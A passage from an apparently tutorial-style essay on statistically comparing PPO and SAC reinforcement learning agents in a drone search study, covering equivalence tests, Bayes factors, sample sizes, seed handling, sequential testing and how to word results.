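$$t_L=\frac{D+\Delta}{\text{SE}},\qquad t_U=\frac{D-\Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

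With many runs, $t_L$ has to be above 1.645 and $t_U$ below −1.645. With few runs, the thresholds come from a t-distribution and are stricter. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level, which leaves 5% on each side of the interval.

For the drone study's first comparison, $t_L$ is 1.36 and $t_U$ is −0.34, so the p-value for equivalence is 0.37. The 90% interval runs from −0.013 to 0.025, so it goes beyond the margin of 0.01 in both directions. The test could not have shown equivalence with a standard error of 0.012, because the interval would extend 0.019 on either side even if the observed difference were zero.

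An ordinary test and an equivalence test can give any combination of results, as these invented cases with a margin of 0.01 show.

| Observed lead | Standard error | p-value for no difference | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.50 | −0.003 to 0.007 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.62 | −0.014 to 0.026 | Not shown | Not shown |
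| 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.025 | 0.005 | below 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.033 | Yes | Not shown |

Only the experiment with the smaller standard error gives evidence of equivalence, even though the two p-values, 0.50 and 0.62, are similar. An observed lead of 0.005 can be real but too small to matter.

### How many runs equivalence takes

Showing that two algorithms are nearly equal usually takes many runs. Suppose that the true difference is zero and each algorithm has $n$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. The 90% interval fits inside the margin if the observed difference is within $\Delta-1.645\,\text{SE}$ of zero. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, that distance has to be 1.28 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean. The margin therefore has to be about 2.93 standard errors. Substituting $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$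 for the standard error gives

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.645+1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 17.1\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The result depends heavily on which spread the analysis has to overcome. These figures are for the drone study and a margin of 0.01.

| Spread between runs | Value | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All of an algorithm's runs, pooled over architectures | 0.060 | about 620 |
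| Runs within a cell, for SAC's three frame-stacking agents | 0.024 | about 100 |
| Runs within a cell, averaged over all eight shared-architecture cells | 0.018 | about 56 |

Most of the pooled spread comes from differences between architectures, which an equal-weight comparison removes. With four architectures, 100 runs per algorithm would mean 25 runs of each algorithm on each architecture. At the study's average training times, 100 runs per algorithm would take about ten months on one machine, and 620 would take about five years.

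All these numbers hold only if the true difference is exactly zero. If one algorithm really leads by 0.005, half the margin, the experiment needs almost three times as many runs.

The drone study's existing data come close to passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. With the inferred run counts, the equal-weight difference over the four architectures is 0.001, and its 90% interval is −0.007 to 0.009. That is inside the margin, and the p-value for equivalence is about 0.03. With only five runs per cell, the interval would be −0.009 to 0.011, which extends slightly beyond the margin. Neither calculation is a proper test, because nobody chose a margin before the experiment.

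Even a properly passed equivalence test would show only that PPO and SAC perform similarly on average across the four networks. PPO's lead with the convolutional network and SAC's lead with the LSTM are both at least four times the equivalence margin. To claim that the algorithms are interchangeable whichever network is used, a researcher has to show equivalence for each network separately.

### Justifying the margin

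The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls this the smallest effect size of interest and recommends setting it before collecting data. A researcher who has already seen the interval can always choose a margin just wide enough to contain it.

Probability efficiency makes this choice fairly concrete. If the probability map is accurate and the camera never misses a person it passes over, an efficiency 0.01 higher means finding one more person in every 100 searches. A rescue team might well think that worthwhile, especially if switching algorithms requires no extra resources once the agent is trained. The team would then need a margin below 0.01, and halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. Converting efficiency into people found is less exact for the ablation's scores, because they are maximums from training.

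A difference in training time can justify a wider margin. The SAC runs took almost twice as long to train as the PPO runs on average, so a developer who retrains often might accept a slightly worse agent from PPO. Only one side of the margin then matters, and a single one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, can show that PPO is not worse by more than the accepted amount.

Researchers can also set a margin from earlier results. Schmidt and Heimel describe pooling previous studies to estimate a known benefit, then deciding how much of it a new treatment must preserve. A reinforcement learning researcher could similarly require a simpler algorithm to keep at least 80% of an established algorithm's improvement over a baseline.

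Margins defined in standard deviations are easier to state but harder to defend. Schmidt and Heimel mention a drug trial that set its margin at 20% of the standard deviation of a cognitive test score. In the drone study, the same rule would give a margin of 0.012 with the pooled standard deviation and 0.004 with the average within-cell standard deviation, even though the way a researcher groups the runs does not change the value of finding a missing person.

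Deriving the margin from the sample size is weaker still. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a study of brain cells, set its margins by solving the approximation above for the margin instead of the number of runs. With 20 runs per algorithm, this rule would give a margin of 0.93 standard deviations, or 0.056 at the pooled spread. That is the smallest margin such an experiment could reliably establish, but a difference of 0.056 in search efficiency would matter a great deal.

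### Bayes factors

Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can support the null hypothesis. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, so a value of 4 in favour of no difference means the data were four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

The hypothesis that a difference exists makes no prediction until the researcher states which differences are plausible. This statement is the prior. A simple choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. If the observed difference is also normally distributed, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is

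$$\text{BF}_{01}=\sqrt{1+\frac{\tau^2}{\text{SE}^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}\right)$$

The next table uses the difference of 0.006 and the recovered standard error of 0.012. The last column gives the probability that there is no difference, for someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely before the experiment.

| Prior standard deviation $\tau$ | Bayes factor for no difference | Probability of no difference afterwards |
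|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 88% |

The data are the same in every row. A wide prior gives much of its probability to large differences, which the data contradict, so it weakens the support for the hypothesis of a difference. A standard deviation of 0.10 implies that leads almost as large as the scores themselves would be unsurprising, which is hard to justify here. With the more realistic values of 0.01 and 0.02, the data hardly favour either hypothesis.

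Small experiments often give inconclusive Bayes factors too. A 2026 psychology study, *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, simulated 10,000 experiments with a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations and counted only Bayes factors above 6 or below 1/6 as evidence. With 30 participants, 38% of the experiments supported the effect, 1% supported its absence and 62% were inconclusive. With 57 participants, 33% were still inconclusive.

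Statisticians disagree about whether data can support a difference of exactly zero. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends Bayes factors to investigate whether there is no effect at all, and equivalence tests and intervals to investigate whether there is no meaningful effect. Schmidt and Heimel argue that no amount of data can establish that a difference is exactly zero, because that would require an estimate with no bias and infinite precision. The two positions are partly compatible, because a Bayes factor can favour zero only over a stated alternative. For PPO and SAC, the better question is whether there is a meaningful difference, because two update rules this different are unlikely to have exactly equal means.

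Bayesian methods can address that question directly. If every true difference was equally plausible beforehand, the first test's figures imply a probability of about 55% that the true difference is within 0.01 of zero. This probability also depends on the prior, but it concerns a difference that someone might care about.

### How common the error is, and whether to abolish thresholds

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. In research with Australian students, 39% took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. In several surveys about non-significant findings, 33% to 60% of respondents chose the correct interpretation. The review left out analyses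 of published articles, so these figures do not measure how often papers contain the error. Tomek and colleagues call this error one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

The mistake is just as easy to make in machine learning. Later runs in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* showed that the methods differed, so it would have been wrong to read the five-run result as showing they were equal. The drone study's change from "not conclusive" to "similar" is a milder case, because the cautious wording appears in the same paper.

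In a 2019 *Nature* commentary, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane used this error to argue against the whole concept of statistical significance. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* quotes their central demand, that researchers stop concluding "no difference" merely because a p-value exceeds a threshold. It applies the point to a study of wild salmon that rejected three hypotheses about how fighting viruses harms the fish because the results were not significant.

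Experimental evidence suggests that significance thresholds distort judgment. Lytsy and colleagues describe two studies in which McShane and others gave researchers summaries of the same data with different p-values. The researchers drew different conclusions depending on whether the p-value crossed the threshold, even when the question concerned only the people in the sample and required no inference.

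Defenders of thresholds reply that the fault lies in how people interpret the results. *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022) argues for explaining the fallacy of treating every non-significant result as proof of no difference, instead of abandoning thresholds. The theory behind significance tests can itself show that anyone who followed this rule would often miss real differences. Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of that theory, used "accepting" a hypothesis only as shorthand for not rejecting it.

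Critics and defenders of significance thresholds would both reject the claim that p = 0.61 shows PPO and SAC to be similar. They differ more over results near the threshold, such as the 35-point SAC lead in the second Pendulum example, where Welch's test gave p = 0.060 and an interval from −2 to 72 points. A critic would report the interval and note that most of it favours SAC. A defender would add that the result does not meet the standard set before training, a standard that limits how often researchers announce differences that do not exist. A paper can report both points. A team that has to choose one algorithm still needs a rule for choosing. According to the American Statistical Association's statement, practical decisions are often yes or no, but they should not be based on the p-value alone.

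## A worked design for comparing PPO and SAC across four architectures

A new experiment on the drone search task could answer the question the published ablation left open, provided the researcher defines that question, the score and the analysis before training starts. The design below takes its spreads and training times from the drone study, but its calculations of statistical power and compute are not in that paper.

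### Average performance or deployment

"Which algorithm is better on average over these four architectures?" and "Which agent should a rescue team deploy?" sound alike but need different experiments.

The average weights the four architectures equally, so every combination of algorithm and architecture needs the same number of runs, including SAC with the convolutional network, which scored only 0.036. A team looking for an agent to deploy has no reason to run that combination ten times. It should also consider recurrent PPO, which scored 0.164 but can't be included in the average because it has no SAC counterpart.

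To choose an agent for deployment, the team could train each of the nine agents three times, then train the best two 15 times each from new seeds. That is 57 runs instead of 80. It would still take nearly four months on one machine if the best two were the autoencoder agents, which train slowly. Because their results vary little between runs, 15 runs each would give 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.010.

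A team flies only one trained network and could choose it from five, so the comparison might also use each algorithm's best score from five runs instead of its mean. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five lies, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. SAC's lead with the autoencoder would then grow from 0.016 to about 0.022, because its runs vary more than PPO's.

The rest of the design is for the average.

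| Decision | Choice made before training |
|---|---|
| Cells | PPO and SAC, each with the fully connected, LSTM, convolutional and autoencoder architectures |
| Evaluation runs | 10 per cell, 80 in all, from new seeds |
| Tuning budget | Training equal to 15 full-length runs per cell, on three tuning seeds |
| Final score | Mean probability efficiency of the network at 10 million steps, over 1,000 new maps |
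| Crashed runs | Stay in the analysis with the score of the last working network |
| Main result | Equal-weight difference between SAC and PPO, with a 95% interval |
| Equivalence margin | 0.015 |

The researcher should train in rounds, running each cell once per round in random order. If the money runs out after seven rounds, the design is still balanced.

Few reinforcement learning researchers write down their criteria in advance, but it is feasible. Yu (2026) did so in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* for a method that trains agents from comparisons between outcomes instead of numerical rewards. Yu used at least ten seeds for each main claim, corrected for multiple comparisons, and reported that the method did not close the gap to ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah.

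### The final score

The drone ablation scored each run by the highest efficiency it reached during training. Sigaud calls using such a maximum "a very bad practice" because it can be an outlier (*Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, course slides). Here the score comes from the final network, tested on maps not used for training or tuning.

A thousand maps are enough to score each run precisely. When Ewers and colleagues tested their small SAC autoencoder agent, its efficiency had a standard deviation of 0.062 between paths, so averaging over 1,000 maps leaves a standard error of about 0.002 in a run's score. Every agent gets the same maps, so an easy set raises both algorithms' scores.

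The experiment measures what each agent achieves within the 10-million-step budget. Ewers and colleagues note that the SAC autoencoder agent's learning curve was still rising at that point. A longer budget might therefore favour SAC more.

### Tuning seeds and evaluation seeds

Each cell gets the same tuning budget, because settings that suit one algorithm or architecture can handicap another. The evaluation must use different seeds from those used for tuning. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) showed how much this matters by tuning SAC on Pendulum and testing the chosen settings on new seeds. The table gives mean returns for settings found by random search.

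| Tuning seeds | Return on tuning seeds | Return on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −89 | −168 |
| 3 | −151 | −159 |
| 5 | −135 | −398 |
| 10 | −145 | −150 |

With a single tuning seed, the search found settings that happened to suit that seed. PB2, a more elaborate search method, did far worse, scoring −78 on its tuning seed and −841 on new ones. For random search, tuning on three seeds removed most of the gap between tuning seeds and new ones. A few bad searches could explain the poor result with five seeds, since its standard deviation across repetitions of the tuning was nearly 500.

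If a paper reports results for its own method on the seeds used for tuning and for the rival on new seeds, this effect alone can give its method a large advantage. Sigaud adds that researchers should never tune the seed itself.

The tuning budget could cover 12 settings at a quarter of the full length, then the best two at full length, with three seeds per setting in both stages. That is equivalent to 15 full-length runs. Eimer and colleagues tested DEHB, a search method that also starts with short runs and extends the promising ones. With a budget of 16 full runs, it slightly outranked hand-tuned settings on simulated robots and video games, even though the hand tuning for the games had taken 810.

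They also found that good settings tended to stand out early in training. But Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the best values for short Atari runs often failed in long ones. Comparing two finalists at full length gives some protection against this, but a setting that starts slowly and finishes well may be eliminated before that comparison.

### Crashed runs

In the drone study, runs crashed only when the agent was already performing very badly, so dropping crashed runs would remove an algorithm's worst results and make it look more reliable than it is.

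*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with DQN, which had rare, catastrophic failures in nearly every environment tested. Scientists who time rats in water mazes commonly exclude very poor performers because they have identified genes that cause such failures, but reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable justification for excluding failed runs. In one environment, about 5% of DQN's runs failed badly, so even with no runs excluded, a set of ten would include no such failure about 60% of the time.

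A crashed run counts as one of the ten, and the researcher tests its last working network on the same 1,000 maps. If no working network exists, the run scores zero. The researcher may repeat a run only if something outside the agent, such as a power cut, caused the crash, and must use the same seed. The paper should report the number of crashes in each cell.

Suppose that eight SAC runs with the convolutional network score 0.100 and two crash at 0.020:

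| Rule for the two crashed runs | Cell mean | SAC's equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.100 | 0.004 higher than under the design's rule |
| Use the last working network | 0.084 | The design's rule |
| Score them as zero | 0.080 | 0.001 lower than under the design's rule |

The choice barely affects the average here, but it would matter much more if most of a cell's runs crashed, as seems to have happened with this cell in the drone study. If tuning reveals an easy fix, the researcher should apply it before the evaluation starts.

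### What comparing within architectures gains

With ten runs in every cell, the pooled mean and the equal-weight mean are the same. Comparing PPO and SAC within each architecture still gives a smaller standard error, because differences between architectures no longer count as noise.

With 40 runs per algorithm, the difference detectable with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors.

| Spread used | $\sigma$ | Standard error | Detectable difference |
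|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled over architectures | 0.060 | 0.0134 | 0.038 |
| Within cells | 0.024 | 0.0054 | 0.015 |

At the pooled spread, detecting a difference of 0.015 would take 250 runs per algorithm instead of 40. The 0.038 figure slightly overstates the problem, because it assumes that the mix of architectures varies by chance. With exactly ten runs per cell, a pooled test would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.031. Accounting for architecture in the analysis still makes the test about twice as sensitive with the same runs.

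The within-cell value of 0.024 is above the eight-cell average of 0.018, but both describe maximum scores, and the scores of final networks may vary more. The tuning runs provide a check early enough to change the number of evaluation runs. Three runs of the chosen setting in each of the eight cells estimate the average spread about as well as 17 runs of a single agent would.

The design is less sensitive to differences within a single architecture, where each algorithm has only ten of its forty runs. The detectable difference there is about 0.032, or about 0.039 at the strictest threshold of Holm's correction for four tests.

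Equivalence is also hard to show. If the true difference is zero, the experiment has about a 74% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.015, but only about a one-in-six chance of establishing it within 0.01. The wider margin suits a developer who would not change algorithms to find one or two more people per 100 searches, but a rescue team may need the narrower one.

### The cost

Training in the drone study took an average of about 25 hours for PPO and 46 for SAC. Forty runs of each would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly 120 days on one machine. This estimate is probably too low, because many SAC runs ended early. Scaling each cell's time up to the full 10 million steps gives about 140 days.

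Tuning takes about 180 machine-days at 15 full-length runs per cell, and the evaluation takes 120. The total is about 300 machine-days, or a month on ten machines. Cutting the evaluation to five runs per cell would save 60 machine-days but raise the smallest detectable average difference from 0.015 to 0.021.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

Researchers who start with a few runs to save time, and add more only if the result is not significant, will get too many false positives unless they correct for the repeated tests. Each test is another chance for noise to produce a significant result, and they stop as soon as one appears.

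If PPO and SAC are equally good and the researcher tests at the 0.05 level after every equal batch of runs, the chance of a false positive grows as follows:

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

These are standard values for normally distributed scores. The increase is slower than for independent tests because each test reuses the earlier runs, but a researcher who kept adding runs and retesting indefinitely would eventually get a significant result from two identical algorithms.

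Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, offer a valid way to test in stages. The researcher chooses the number of stages $K$ and the number of runs per algorithm in each stage, $N$, in advance. After stage $k$, AdaStop calculates

$$T_k=\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(S_i-P_i\big)\Big|$$

where $S_i$ and $P_i$ are the sums of SAC's and PPO's scores in stage $i$. It then shuffles the algorithm labels within each stage many times and recalculates $T_k$ for every shuffle. It sets a boundary that at most a share $\alpha/K$ of all the shuffles cross for the first time at stage $k$, where $\alpha$ is the significance level. If the real $T_k$ is above the boundary, AdaStop declares a difference and stops. Otherwise the researcher trains the next $N$ runs. The $K$ shares add up to at most $\alpha$, so the overall false-positive rate stays at or below 5%.

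AdaStop requires very strong evidence to stop early. With four stages of five runs each, it stops after the first stage only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. When comparing more than two agents, it tests the largest difference first and controls the chance of any false positive across all comparisons.

Sigaud summarizes AdaStop as adding one seed at a time until the difference is confirmed. This summary leaves out the stopping boundaries and the fixed maximum number of seeds, without which the procedure would be invalid.

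Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores published by Colas and colleagues. With up to five stages of four runs, it reached 82% power using 12 runs per algorithm on average. They compare this with the 15 runs that Colas and colleagues' table gives for ordinary tests at 80% power, but that table's column labels are wrong. With the labels corrected, Welch's test needs about 18 runs for 82% power, so AdaStop saves a third of the runs instead of a fifth.

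AdaStop saves no runs when two agents are nearly equal. On the simulated robot Hopper, it used all 30 runs for both SAC and PPO and found no difference. Mathieu and colleagues write that the two "perform equally", but a non-significant result does not show that. On another robot, an optional rule for ending a comparison early without a detected difference cut the number of runs from 30 to 10.

As with other permutation tests, the error guarantee is exact only if the two agents' scores have the same distribution, not just the same mean. In simulations with equal means, the false-positive rate reached almost 10% when one agent's scores had two peaks and 20% when one agent did much better in a tenth of its runs. Mathieu and colleagues therefore advise allowing for at least 30 runs per agent.

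Ten runs per cell is well short of that. AdaStop also does not average over architectures. Shuffling the PPO and SAC labels within each architecture would assume that the two algorithms perform the same on all four, which the drone data contradict.

For this design, a simpler correction from clinical trials would work better. The researcher tests the equal-weight difference after five runs per cell and again after ten, using Pocock's threshold of p < 0.029 each time. If the true lead is 0.02, the experiment would stop halfway about two thirds of the time, saving 60 machine-days when it does. The estimated lead after an early stop tends to be too high, because the experiment is more likely to stop early when the observed difference happens to be large.

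### Adjusting scores with training logs

The other way to save runs is to explain some of the variation between them. If runs that do well early also tend to finish well, part of a run's final score is predictable from its training log. Subtracting that part leaves less noise:

$$Y_{\text{adj}}=Y-\theta\,(X-\bar{X})$$

Here $Y$ is a run's final score, $X$ is a number from its log, $\bar{X}$ is the average of $X$ over the cell, and $\theta$ is the slope relating $X$ and $Y$. If the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $\rho$, the variance falls by at most a fraction $\rho^2$.

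Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tried this on image classifiers. Huang trained each combination of three architectures and three datasets 50 times, for a total of 450 runs, and used the validation loss (the error on held-out images) logged a third of the way through training.

Each model had its own slope and average. A joint adjustment could remove part of the effect under study, since one model may be ahead early because it is better. The same would apply to PPO and SAC.

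With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest reduction is about what ten extra runs per model would give, but it needs no additional training. With ten runs per model, the adjustment widened all nine intervals, by up to 12%, because ten runs are too few to estimate the slope well.

Searching the logs for a better predictor increased the variance in six of nine combinations. Each combination had between 672 and 1,719 candidate numbers, and the search chose the one most correlated with the final score. For one model, the best early validation measure explained 23% of the variance, but automatic selection raised the variance by 38%. The search tended to pick numbers that matched the noise in the runs used for selection.

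Huang did not test reinforcement learning, where early returns might predict final scores better because an agent's early luck affects the data it later learns from. A single slope for each algorithm, estimated from all 40 of its runs, would also be more stable. But the most useful predictors differed between architectures in the image study, so one slope might fit none of the four well. With ten runs per cell, the adjusted interval is best reported alongside the ordinary one as an exploratory result.

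The adjustment would also be unsuitable for the drone study's original score. If that score is the best value reached during training, the log helps determine it and so can't be an independent predictor of it.

### Wording the result

The model sentences below use invented results with the standard errors this design would give. When the difference is clear, the sentence should give its size and name the architectures it covers:

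> SAC scored 0.021 higher than PPO on average, with the four architectures weighted equally (95% interval 0.010 to 0.032, p < 0.001, 40 runs per algorithm).

A claim of equivalence needs the margin and the time at which the researcher chose it:

> SAC scored 0.002 higher than PPO on average (90% interval −0.007 to 0.011). The interval lies inside the margin of 0.015 we chose before training, so the algorithms were equivalent within that margin on average over these four architectures.

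For an inconclusive result, the interval tells readers what remains possible:

> SAC scored 0.009 higher than PPO on average (95% interval −0.002 to 0.020, p = 0.10). The data are consistent with a small PPO lead, no difference, or a SAC lead of up to 0.020. They do not show which algorithm is better or that the two are equivalent.

Yu writes that learning from comparisons led to "no detectable" loss in performance. That is more accurate than "no loss", but without an interval, readers can't tell how large a loss the study could have missed.

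If the ranking changes with the architecture, the separate results should come before the average:

PPO led by 0.060 with the convolutional network (95% interval 0.037 to 0.083), and SAC led by 0.040 with the LSTM (0.017 to 0.063). The gap between PPO and SAC differed significantly between these two architectures, after correction for comparing all pairs of architectures (p < 0.001). The average gap over all four architectures was close to zero, which describes neither case.

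The paper should include all 80 scores alongside any of these sentences. Other researchers could then apply a different test or weight the architectures by how often they expect to use them.
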